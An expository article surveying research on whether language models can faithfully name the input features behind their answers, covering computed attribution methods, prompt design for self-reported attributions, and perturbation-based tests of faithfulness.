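# Asking Language Models Which Input Features Drove Their Answers

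## What does it mean for a model to name the features behind its answer?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can sort a text into a category and then list the parts of the text that led to its answer. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a typical case. A user gave ChatGPT one sentence from a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film and asked whether it was positive or negative. ChatGPT said the sentence appeared to be positive and that the phrases "gorgeously elaborate," "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth" suggested admiration for the film.

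Read literally, that last remark is about the review, and anyone who had read the review could have made it. Most users will take it to mean that these three phrases pushed ChatGPT towards answering "positive", which could be false even if the remark is true of the review. Unlike the other two phrases, "Middle-earth" only names the place where the story happens. It may have pushed the answer towards "positive", because people who write about Tolkien's world tend to love it, or it may have had no effect, and nobody can tell which from the list.

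An input feature is any part of the input that might have influenced the answer, such as a word, a sentence, a field in a patient's record, or a named factor like an applicant's income. Attribution means assigning credit to features for that influence. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) define it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature, usually a number. They use "explanation" more broadly, to include rules and comparable examples.

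The granularity of an attribution is the size of its features, which someone must choose. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses a prompt that begins "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer" and has the model fill in Dave's hobbies. At the finest granularity, the features are tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which can be smaller than words ("spending" may be split into "sp" and "ending"). Miglani and colleagues prefer five features here: name, city, state, occupation and pronoun. They do so because changing "Palm" alone would put Dave in a city that doesn't exist, and the resulting change in the model's output would reveal little about the role of the real city.

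### Named by the model, or computed and put into words

A verbalized attribution is a statement in words of which input features influenced an answer. It is a self-reported attribution if the model itself gives the statement when asked. A verbalized computed attribution starts instead from a computed attribution, which is a set of importance scores from an outside procedure. A template or a second model then turns the scores into a sentence, which can look exactly like a self-report.

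Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, produced both computed and self-generated explanations for the same question-answering models. For the computed kind, they used MExGen, a program that scores parts of a passage by altering them and recording how the answer changes. They inserted the highest-scoring parts into a fixed template, "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o-mini was told to reword the same parts into one fluent sentence without adding anything. For the self-generated kind, they asked each model to justify its own answer.

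The two kinds go wrong in different places. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) describes the computed route in two steps. An explainer e takes the words W and the model m and returns scores, e(W, m) = S. A verbalizer v then takes the words and the scores and returns a sentence, v(W, S). The scores may misdescribe the model, and the sentence may misdescribe the scores. The paper shows the second failure with a news item that a classifier had labeled as business. Given the scores, GPT-3.5 wrote a fluent explanation that singled out "group" and "growth", two of the lowest-scoring words in the text, presumably because both sound like business. A template that copies the highest-scoring words cannot make this mistake, though it will still report bad scores. A self-report has no S, so there is no intermediate record to check the sentence against.

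Models also produce free-text rationales and chains of thought, and neither is quite an attribution. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes a rationale as a justification that may bring in information from outside the input, such as the claim that critics rarely write this way about films they dislike. A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes before its final answer, and the answer then depends on both the input and that reasoning. These categories overlap, since many rationales quote a phrase or two from the input. But an attribution identifies particular pieces of the input, so someone can remove them and run the model again. Sun notes that this can't be done with a free-text rationale.

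In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) want a model that cites sources to credit supplied information when, and only when, its answer depended on it. They consider a user who suggests an answer along with the question. If the model would have given that answer anyway, crediting the user is a false attribution, however well the suggestion supports the answer. If the model gave the answer only because the user suggested it, not crediting the user is an omission. This standard is stricter than asking a model to point to supporting evidence, and a model cannot meet it by citing everything it was given.

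### How computed attributions work

The simplest method is occlusion, also known as leave-one-out: delete one feature and run the model again. With f(x) for the model's output on the full text, the score of a word w is a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w). Suppose a classifier gives the review "A warm and funny film" a probability of 0.95 of being positive. (The numbers are invented.)

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" | Score of the deleted word |
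|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | 0.95 | |
| warm and funny film | 0.95 | "A": 0.00 |
| A and funny film | 0.92 | "warm": 0.03 |
| A warm funny film | 0.94 | "and": 0.01 |
| A warm and film | 0.90 | "funny": 0.05 |
| A warm and funny | 0.95 | "film": 0.00 |

The order looks right, but the sizes look implausible. Suppose that deleting "warm" and "funny" together lowers the probability to 0.50. The pair then accounts for a drop of 0.45, but occlusion assigns the two words only 0.08 between them, because when one is deleted, the other still supports the answer. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a model can stay confident on inputs that deletion has reduced to nonsense, so its output on them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary sentences.

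*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deals with the covering problem by deleting several words at a time. It draws random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each partial text, and fits a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its score. Partial texts close to the original get more weight, so the regression minimises the sum of π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]², where f is the classifier, g is the linear model, and π(z) shrinks as the partial text z moves away from the full one. A cap on the number of words keeps the explanation readable. In the toy review, if "A", "and" and "film" stay fixed, there are four texts, with and without "warm" and "funny". With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.215 for "warm" and 0.235 for "funny", far above the occlusion scores. Halving the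 weight for each deleted word lowers them to about 0.15 and 0.17, and nothing in the classifier determines which weighting is correct.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payout among players. To score features, the method adds them one at a time in some order, records how much the output changes as each one enters, and averages over all possible orders. "Warm" adds 0.40 if it enters before "funny" (0.50 to 0.90) and 0.03 if it enters after (0.92 to 0.95), which averages to 0.215; "funny" gets 0.235, and the two scores add up to the pair's total effect of 0.45. For n features the general formula is φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[f(S with i) − f(S)], where the sum runs over every set S of the other features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other additive scoring has three properties at once: the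 scores, added to a base value, equal the model's output; an absent feature gets zero; and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows. They also found the weighting under which a LIME-style regression returns Shapley values. The number of subsets grows quickly, from 32 for five words to over a million for twenty, so practical versions sample a few orders and average those. The scores also depend on what one chooses to replace a missing feature with, such as a blank or a typical value.

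Gradient methods score features without deleting them. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network gives it for every feature. A word can't be changed slightly, so these methods work on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and combine the results into one score per token. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual input, which helps where the output has levelled off and the local gradient is close to zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed, so that the total stays constant. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that the result equals the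 occlusion scores in a purely linear network, but that the two differ in transformers, the network design behind current language models. In their small example, a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 and relevance is split equally at each multiplication. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12; if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero at a time, gives each input 24 in both cases.

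Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They cite a comparison of six methods in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. This matters for self-reports because researchers often judge them against computed attributions. If a self-report disagrees with LIME, either one may be wrong, or the two may describe slightly different things.

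### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of an explanation that people tend to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Nobody can observe the process directly, so in practice "faithful" means that an explanation did well on some stated test, and different tests can give different results.

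An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the features it names are a poor basis for the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it got 94% right on posts it had not seen. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the deciding words. These words are not a sensible way to recognise an atheist, but the classifier apparently did rely on them. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheism group, so the classifier had learned to use words from message headers. A list with "God" and "scripture" on it would have seemed more plausible but hidden this fault.

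Jacovi and Goldberg worry about the reverse case, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a sensible-looking explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, since people who could recognise the true explanation would not need one. They also want faithfulness measured by degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out and would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

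An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. If a model labels a glowing review negative because it reads one comma as sarcastic, an explanation that identifies the comma is faithful, and probably more useful than the label.

### Why ask the model at all?

Researchers ask a model to name the features behind its answer mostly because doing so takes little time and computation. A self-report comes in the same reply as the answer, while occlusion needs one run per feature plus one for the full text. The standard LIME software defaults to 5,000 runs per explanation. Huang and colleagues, who were paying OpenAI for each run, cut this to ten runs per token. That averaged 183 runs per sentence and still took about 20 minutes for each sentence. Gradient methods and relevance propagation need the model's weights, which the companies behind many of the most capable models do not release.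 Huang and colleagues could not see the probabilities that ChatGPT assigned to its words either, so for f(x) they used a confidence figure that it wrote as text.

Self-explanations are also accessible to people without technical training, which *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) counts among their main attractions. A doctor will get more from a sentence than from a column of decimals. But the paper warns that fluency makes unfaithful explanations harder to catch.

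Asking a model to name the features behind its answer assumes that it can report on its own processing, and researchers disagree about whether it can. Herrewijnen and colleagues think it can't, because the model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. They may be too quick to rule this out. While a transformer writes its explanation, it still draws on intermediate values that it computed while reading the review, so some trace of the process is available to it. It remains unclear whether the model uses that trace as a record of its own workings.

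In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose two requirements for introspection. A model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone could not supply, which they call privileged access. The report must also come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations, since a simple alarm triggered by an internal quantity could be accurate without monitoring in this sense. They judge the current evidence insufficient. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) is more encouraging. It describes models that learned through further training to weigh the attributes of, say, two condos in a preset way and could then state the weights. Singh and colleagues note, however, that these models may be recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing the choice as it happens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the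 results on privileged access mixed. Human self-reports are not a reliable benchmark, since participants in experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977 confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them.

A model can correctly report what influenced its answer without introspecting. Zhou and colleagues define influence entirely by what the model answers with and without a piece of information, and they don't claim that the model introspects. ChatGPT could name "gorgeously elaborate" by guessing, as a human reader would, which words affect the answer. If deleting the phrase changed the answer, the guess would be right. Guessing this way would fail when the deciding word was one a reader wouldn't expect to matter, such as "Posting".

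## How is the question put to the model?

Researchers have no standard way to ask a model which features drove its answer, so they write their own prompts. Each prompt determines how large the features are, what the model may call them, whether it scores them, and whether it lists them before or after the answer. These choices affect the list, and some also affect the answer.

### Two prompts for the same input

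Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, study models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing. One of their illustrations is a pair of camera records. It suits a comparison of granularities because each record already consists of fields, and each field of words. A complete prompt for a coarse list could look like this (the wording is invented):

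> Here are two records from online shops. Decide whether they describe the same product.
>
> Record A. Model: Nikon D850. Sensor: Full-frame CMOS.
>
> Record B. Model: Nikon D750. Sensor: CMOS.
>
> Write "yes" or "no" on the first line. Then score each field from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced your answer. Use exactly these names: A-model, A-sensor, B-model, B-sensor. Put one field on each line and add nothing else.

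And this would get a fine list from the same input:

> Here are two records from online shops. Decide whether they describe the same product.
>
> Record A. Model: Nikon D850. Sensor: Full-frame CMOS.
>
> Record B. Model: Nikon D750. Sensor: CMOS.
>
> Write "yes" or "no" on the first line. Then score each word in the field values from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced your answer. Copy every word exactly and put A or B in front of it, as in "A CMOS", to show which record it comes from. Put one word on each line and add nothing else.

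The coarse prompt should produce four scores and the fine one seven. Teofili and colleagues imagine a fine list for this pair that gives "D850" 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "Full-frame" 0.1, which shows that the model numbers mattered and the maker's name probably didn't. A coarse list gives "Nikon D850" a single score, so a reader can't tell which part mattered. But real records are longer than this example. Those in the camera dataset Teofili and colleagues use have seven fields and average 229 words, and few people would read a score for every word.

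### Which names the model may use

If a model chooses its own feature names, it might attribute its answer to "investible assets" on one run, "the client's wealth" on the next and "a large portfolio" on a third. A person would take these for the same feature, but a program that changes the feature and reruns the model needs the name of the field to edit.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the bank BNY had models match a client with one of 13 financial advisors and rate the risk of a chatbot prompt from 1 to 5, using made-up data for both tasks. Before they could test anything, they had to decide how to ask for the features, so they compared 13 formats for getting a model to name and rank three. The formats varied the markers (numbers, letters or bullets), the tone (neutral, assertive, Socratic or analytical) and the layout of the reply (plain text,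 sections, JSON or step by step). Three also told the model about the evaluation. Twelve of the 13 let the model word the features freely. The other listed the allowed names (18 client fields for the advisor task and eight risk categories for the prompt task) and told the model to use only those.

Pawar and colleagues measured positional instability, the fraction of the three positions whose text changes when the model gets the same input again. Fixed names cut the average from 0.929 to 0.235 for advisors and from 0.858 to 0.240 for risky prompts, compared with an otherwise matched prompt that allowed free wording.

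Some of this improvement comes from how the measure counts changes. It counts a paraphrase as a change, and fixed names rule out paraphrases, so the free-wording models may have been more consistent than 0.929 suggests. It also counts a swap between the first and second features as a change in two of the three positions, so one such swap in roughly every third repeat would be enough to produce 0.235. Pawar and colleagues give figures only for the matched pair of prompts, so their comparison can't show whether letters work better than numbers or whether a Socratic tone does any harm.

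A stable list can also be wrong every time. If a model always named "age" first, followed by the same two fields, its instability would be zero, even if changing the client's age never changed its recommendation. Pawar and colleagues are clear about this. They chose fixed names because the model kept giving the same ones, which made the features easy to edit and test. When they ran those tests, they found that the model had often left a more influential feature out of the three it named.

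Another drawback, which they don't discuss, is that the model can't report a feature that is missing from the list. In the advisor task, the input includes the 13 advisors' records, but the model may cite only client fields. If it tended to pick whichever advisor came first, no permitted reply would reveal this. The classifier that recognised atheists by the word "Posting" had a similar fault, since it relied on a feature that nobody would have put on a list of allowed features.

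Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, compromise by letting their models name any word in the input and discarding replies that contain other words. The models can still name "Posting", and a program can identify exactly what to remove. This works less well for coarse features, because somebody has to decide where each feature begins and ends before the model can copy it.

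### Scores, short lists, single words and redacted texts

The most demanding format is a score for every feature. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate every word and punctuation mark of a film review between −1 and 1, to three decimal places. They had trouble getting consistently formatted replies until they specified a Python list. Their template put the review between tags, showed the expected output format, and told the model to do its best even if the sentence made no sense. Without that last instruction, ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify sentences with words missing.

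ChatGPT made little use of the three decimals. Reviews averaged 18.2 words, but the scores for a review took an average of only 2.72 distinct values when the model wrote them before its answer, and 5.69 when it wrote them afterwards. Most were round numbers such as 0.5 or 0.75. With 2.72 values, six or seven words share each score on average, so the full list ranks the words much less finely than it appears to. Huang and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT, whose training rewarded humanlike replies, was giving the kind of numbers a person would give. A person might well rate the word "portrait" 0.5 but would be unlikely to choose 0.6423.

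Huang and colleagues tried to fix this by adding worked examples with scores that weren't round numbers. The new scores were less round, but there were still only a few distinct ones, and ChatGPT copied scores from the examples. If "the" had a score of 0.163 in an example, "the" in the next review was likely to get 0.163 as well. The researchers had made up the example scores by intuition, so a copied score was their guess about a different review. They went back to prompts without examples.

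A top-k list, which names the k most important features without scores, is closer to how ChatGPT explains itself unprompted. Huang and colleagues set k at about one word in five, while Pawar and colleagues always ask for three features. Any fixed number will sometimes be wrong. If a single word decided the answer, a model asked for three features still has to name two more. Many of the chatbot prompts in Pawar and colleagues' test contain only three kinds of risk, and for those prompts a correct list of all three reveals only their order.

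Doi and colleagues ask the model for only one word. For the text "I hate waking up early", the model first classifies the sentiment and then names the most important word, "hate". This is easy to test because there is only one word to remove, and the model can't improve its chances by naming half the sentence. But one word can't express a combination such as "not good", where neither word would have the same effect alone, so they also use an open-ended request: "List all and only the most important words for determining the sentiment." This wording discourages the model from leaving out important words or adding unimportant ones, but it can't prevent either.

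The model can also mark the features in the text itself. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models rewrite a paragraph, replacing the important words with "REDACTED" so that nobody could determine its sentiment. They thought this might be easier for a model than listing words, because language models are good at copying text. Researchers can run the model on the redacted paragraph without further editing, but the redactions don't rank or score the words. A model could also satisfy the request by redacting the whole paragraph. Madsen and colleagues point out that this would be faithful but useless, though they didn't see it happen.

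When the explanation is ordinary prose, an instruction about length partly controls how many features the model mentions, as k does. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) added a sentence to the prompt that set the explanation's length, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and then checked whether the explanation mentioned a word they had inserted into the input. Models that followed the instruction to write more mentioned more of the inserted words that had changed their answer, but also more of those that had made no difference. Asking for a longer explanation therefore didn't make the models better at telling the two apart.

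### Is the question about the text or about the model?

In many of these prompts, researchers don't ask the model what influenced it. Madsen and colleagues ask for the most important words "for determining the sentiment", which is a question about the text. In their top-k template, Huang and colleagues ask for the most significant words, ranked from most to least positive. For a negative review, this ranking puts the word that probably mattered most at the bottom. Pawar and colleagues, by contrast, tell the model to analyse each feature's contribution to "your decision".

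One film review in Huang and colleagues' paper shows how much the replies can differ. It praises the film as a "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". In the explanation-first version, ChatGPT was asked to rate the importance of each word on a scale from negative to positive sentiment, and it gave "conflicted" −0.5. In the answer-first version, it was asked to rate on the same scale how important each word was "to your classification", and it gave "conflicted" 0.8. Both scores are defensible, because "conflicted" is a gloomy word but is also part of the praise here. The prompts also differ in order, so the wording may not have caused the change of sign, but anyone who compares such scores across prompts should first check that they measure the same thing.

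Besides the neutral version, Madsen and colleagues asked what "you" would classify the sentiment as and what "a human" would. They expected "you" to matter if the model had some capacity to model itself. With the largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, the choice barely affected classification accuracy, and they describe their findings on faithfulness as robust to changes of prompt. These results give no sign that the word "you" gave the model access to special self-knowledge. The test would be worth repeating on current models.

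### Before the answer, after it, or in a separate message

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so the answer can depend on the list of features only if the model writes the list first. Siegel and colleagues, who tried both orders on 75 models, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if the answer depended on it, which rules out explanations written after the answer. Those can still be faithful in the second sense, by accurately describing how the model decided. Siegel and colleagues also found that models tended to be more confident in their answers when they explained first, which makes sense if the answer depends on the explanation.

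The explanation-first order can make it harder to tell how the model reads its input. Suppose the model lists "rhythms", "experience" and "watch" and then calls the review positive. If "rhythms" is deleted from the review and the prompt is run again, the model will write a new list, and the answer may change because of that list.

Putting the answer first avoids this, but the request for an explanation can still affect the answer. When one prompt asks for both, as in the two camera prompts above, the model reads the instruction to explain before it answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt self-explanations partly because asking for one may change the decision it is supposed to explain. Huang and colleagues say that the same model with two different prompts is in effect two models. When they computed occlusion and LIME scores to compare with ChatGPT's lists, they kept the whole prompt and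 discarded the explanations it produced. They couldn't do this for the top-k lists, which need a different prompt, so they treated those lists as another model's explanation of the original model.

The clean solution is to ask in two steps. Doi and colleagues get the answer in one message and request the important word in a follow-up in the same conversation. This requires one more message, but the answer can't depend on a request the model hasn't seen yet, and the model can still see which answer it has to explain. Madsen and colleagues' word-list prompt contains only the paragraph and the request, not an earlier answer from the model. This avoids pressure to defend an earlier answer, but the model might list words that support "positive" after having answered "negative" elsewhere. Both teams check the explanation in a new conversation, where the model can't see it and simply act in line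 with it.

### Does asking still make the answers worse?

In 2023, asking ChatGPT to explain its answers apparently made it less accurate. Huang and colleagues compared five prompts on 100 film reviews. ChatGPT classified 92% correctly when it wasn't asked for an explanation. When it also had to score every word, accuracy was 88% with the answer first and 85% with the scores first. When it had to give a top-k list of words instead, accuracy was 83% with the answer first and 80% with the list first. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding up word scores is a poor way to judge sentiment, so a model that bases its answer on such scores will be less accurate.

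The individual gaps are small. With 100 reviews, the difference between 88% and 85% is three reviews, which could easily be chance. The difference between 92% and 80% is less likely to be chance, but the prompts also described the model's role differently, so the request to explain may not have caused all of it.

Newer results suggest that a simple list now costs little. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, had four models classify images after seeing one or five labelled examples of each class. They varied the explanation from none at all, through a plain list of visual features in short phrases, to axioms in a formal logic that define each class by its features. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with axioms, and the paper presents this as the cost of explaining. The results for each model look different:

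| Model | Label only | Plain feature list | Formal axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 96.9% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.4% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3 VL 8B | 95.1% | 93.8% | 83.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

Two of the models lost nothing with a plain list, and the other two lost 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. About five-sixths of the average drop with axioms comes from Qwen, the smallest model, which had trouble producing the axioms at all. The plain list is fairly similar to the top-k lists that accompanied ChatGPT's largest losses, so the loss does seem to have shrunk. The comparison is inexact because a phrase about a petal is a coarser feature than a word in a review.

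*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that in most cases language models classified texts no better when they received a generated explanation with each one.

Accuracy can also stay level while individual decisions change, and this matters more for attribution. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares models' choices between risky options with those of an idealised rational agent. Most conversational models (those without special training in step-by-step reasoning) chose more like that agent when the prompt also asked for a one-sentence explanation. They were often less rational when asked for a full mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence. Claude 4.5 Haiku chose less like the rational agent in both cases. So a bank that starts asking a model already in use for explanations may get different decisions, and the explanations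 will describe those new decisions.

### How much the ranking depends on the prompt

Teofili and colleagues measured how much a model's ranking of features changes across three styles of prompt. The zero-shot prompt explains the task and the output format but gives no examples. The step-by-step prompt has the model write out intermediate reasoning. The third adds ten solved pairs of records, five matching and five not, each with an explanation. All three ask for a yes-or-no answer, a score for each feature, and an edited pair of records that would reverse the answer.

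They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose one camera prompt produces the ranking A-model, B-model, A-sensor, B-sensor, and another produces B-model, A-model, B-sensor, A-sensor. Four of the six pairs agree and two don't, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33.

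These are the averages over ten datasets, for scores at the level of fields:

| Prompts compared | ChatGPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 4.6 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot and step-by-step | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Zero-shot and worked examples | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Step-by-step and worked examples | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.37 |

On single datasets, tau was often between 0 and 0.5 for Llama and Claude, while ChatGPT-5 stayed around 0.6. If there are no ties, 0.6 means that the two rankings agree on 80% of the pairs, and Claude's average of about 0.35 means roughly two-thirds. Random rankings would agree on about half. On an artificial dataset with 105 fields per record, all three models scored only 0.08 to 0.24. Teofili and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to 0, and results varied little between repeated runs, so chance explains little of the disagreement.

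The step-by-step and zero-shot rankings could both be right, so the evidence doesn't quite show that the rankings are mostly made up. If a model with a different prompt is in effect a different model, the two versions may have relied on different fields. Finding out requires testing each ranking against the answers that the same prompt produces. When Teofili and colleagues did this, worked examples tended to make the field rankings of ChatGPT-5 and Llama more faithful than zero-shot prompts did, but had little effect on Claude's. Without such a test, a ranking from one prompt is weak evidence about answers from another.

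Worked examples may help partly by showing the model what kind of explanation to write, but this also creates a risk. Besides the score copying that Huang and colleagues saw, Siegel and colleagues found that using human-written explanations as examples changed how many factors models mentioned. Models mentioned fewer factors on two datasets where the human explanations were short, and more on a third where they were longer. The length of the human explanations presumably had no effect on how many factors were behind the model's answer.

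*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Free-text self-explanations helped other models predict what the explained model would do, and this held when the researchers varied the prompt. This result is compatible with low values of tau, because explanations can be useful on average under every prompt even if the explanation of a particular answer changes from prompt to prompt. Those changes matter to someone who has to justify rejecting a single loan application.

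Researchers also disagree about whether a prompt should tell the model how to work out its list. Teofili and colleagues specify the format and meaning of the scores, but deliberately don't say how to compute them. They argue that prescribing a method would test how well the model follows instructions, while they want to know how reliable the explanations it gives on its own are. Pawar and colleagues instead tell the model to consider, for each feature, "if this feature were different, would the outcome change?", and whether the feature alone would settle the outcome. They then test these two properties.

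Teofili and colleagues' approach better shows what an ordinary user gets, since few users will describe a procedure. A company that wants the most accurate list it can get has no reason to leave out instructions that help, but there is little sign so far that they do. Pawar and colleagues tried four more elaborate procedures, in which the model imagined changed inputs, broke the decision into parts before ranking, combined several attempts, or criticised and revised its first list. None consistently brought the ranking closer to the features that changed the model's decision.

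## How can a named feature be checked?

If a model reports that a word influenced its answer, the obvious check is to change the word, rerun the model and see whether the answer changes. Nearly every test of a self-reported attribution does a version of this. The tests differ in how many features the researcher changes at once, what replaces them, and whether a new answer or a new probability is recorded. These choices can determine whether the model's list of features looks faithful.

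### Deleting the named words

The simplest measure is the decision flip rate, the fraction of inputs for which deleting the top-ranked word changes the answer. It requires only the model's answers, so it works on any chatbot. But it can't detect an influence too weak to change the answer. For example, if deleting "funny" from the review "A warm and funny film" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.95 to 0.90, the answer is still "positive", so by this measure "funny" has no effect.

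Two other measures use the probability itself. If R is the set of named words, comprehensiveness is f(x) − f(x without R), and a large value is good because it means the prediction depended on those words. Sufficiency is f(x) − f(R alone), and a small value is good because it means the named words nearly reproduce the original result. With "warm" and "funny" as R, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. If the text "warm funny" gets 0.93 (also invented), sufficiency is 0.02. Researchers often average each measure over several list lengths so the result doesn't depend on one cutoff. Neither measure penalises naming extra words. A model that named all five words would get a perfect sufficiency of 0, and probably a high comprehensiveness too.

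If the model ranks every word, a researcher can delete them one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the probability after each deletion. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. With n words, and fₖ for the probability after k deletions, the area is (1/n) × Σ (fₖ₋₁ + fₖ)/2. Suppose "A", "and" and "film" have no effect. A ranking that starts with "funny" and "warm" gives probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and then 0.50 after that, for an area of 0.625. A ranking that puts "warm" and "funny" last gives an area of about 0.90. But swapping the top two words only changes the area from 0.625 to 0.629, so the area is almost no help in telling which of them matters more.

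Huang and colleagues used two related measures in 2023. One was the fraction of words they had to delete before the answer flipped. The other was the rank correlation between the words' scores and the changes caused by deleting each word alone. They concluded that the confidence figures ChatGPT wrote were too coarse for such calculations to mean much. They also doubted that a person could say how much one missing word in a long sentence changes their judgement.

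### Redacted words in a new conversation

Madsen and colleagues designed their 2024 check for models that return only answers. The model classifies a paragraph and lists the words needed to determine its sentiment. A program replaces those words with "REDACTED". In a new conversation, the model classifies the redacted paragraph and may answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The list passes if the model can no longer classify the paragraph. The faithfulness score is the fraction of lists that pass, counting only paragraphs that the model originally classified correctly.

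This standard is demanding. If a review contains ten words of praise and the model names the three that influenced it most, the review may still be classified as "positive" without them, and the list fails. In their results, the largest Llama 2 did well on simple puzzles about where a person is and on judging whether one text follows from another, but poorly on film reviews. The difference between the texts may partly explain this, since only two words matter in each puzzle, but it can't fully explain it, because the much smaller Mistral did well on the reviews.

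Madsen and colleagues treat a failed check as weaker evidence than a passed one, since a different prompt might have produced a better list. But they point out that a model could pass merely by imitating people well, both when it classifies and when it picks out words.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure to edits. They asked each model to edit its input as little as possible so that its answer would change, then had it classify the edited text. The flip rate is the share of edits that change the answer, (1/N) × Σ 1[f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)], where N is the number of inputs, x′ᵢ is the edited version of input xᵢ, and the bracket counts as 1 if the answer changed and 0 otherwise. Across ten models, ranging from one billion to more than 70 billion parameters, the flip rate correlated with size at 0.87 and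 rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

An edit can flip the answer without revealing anything about the original decision. For example, adding "I hated every minute" to a glowing review would probably flip most models' answers. Kalyvas and colleagues therefore also measure closeness, which is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer text, and the share of edits inside passages that human annotators marked as evidence. The second measure is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. When the researchers made the models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the annotators but tended to flip fewer answers.

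### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Pawar and colleagues, who studied advisor recommendations and risky prompts, test one feature at a time and repeat each test three times:

- Necessity score: PN = runs in which changing the feature changed the answer ÷ valid runs.
- Sufficiency score: PS = runs in which keeping the feature and removing the other changeable ones preserved the answer ÷ valid runs.

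The sufficiency test in the advisor task keeps one client field, replaces the other 17 with "UNKNOWN", and leaves the advisors' records unchanged. High scores are good on both measures, unlike on the older sufficiency measure. With three valid runs, a score can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The scores don't reflect the size of a change, so lowering a risk rating from 5 to 4 counts as much as lowering it from 5 to 1.

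Both scores are needed because of redundancy. Suppose someone gives a model a passage and asks where a treaty was signed. Two sentences in the passage each state that it was Lisbon. If either one is deleted, the model reads the other and still answers "Lisbon", so neither is necessary. If either one is kept on its own, the answer is also "Lisbon", so both are sufficient. A test of necessity alone would suggest that the model ignored both sentences. The scores look different when the evidence is arranged in other ways:

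| Where the answer "Lisbon" comes from | Necessity of each sentence | Sufficiency of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two sentences states it | 0 | 1 |
| One sentence places the signing in the minister's home town; another gives her home town as Lisbon | 1 | 0 |
| The model knew it from training and didn't need the passage | 0 | 1 |

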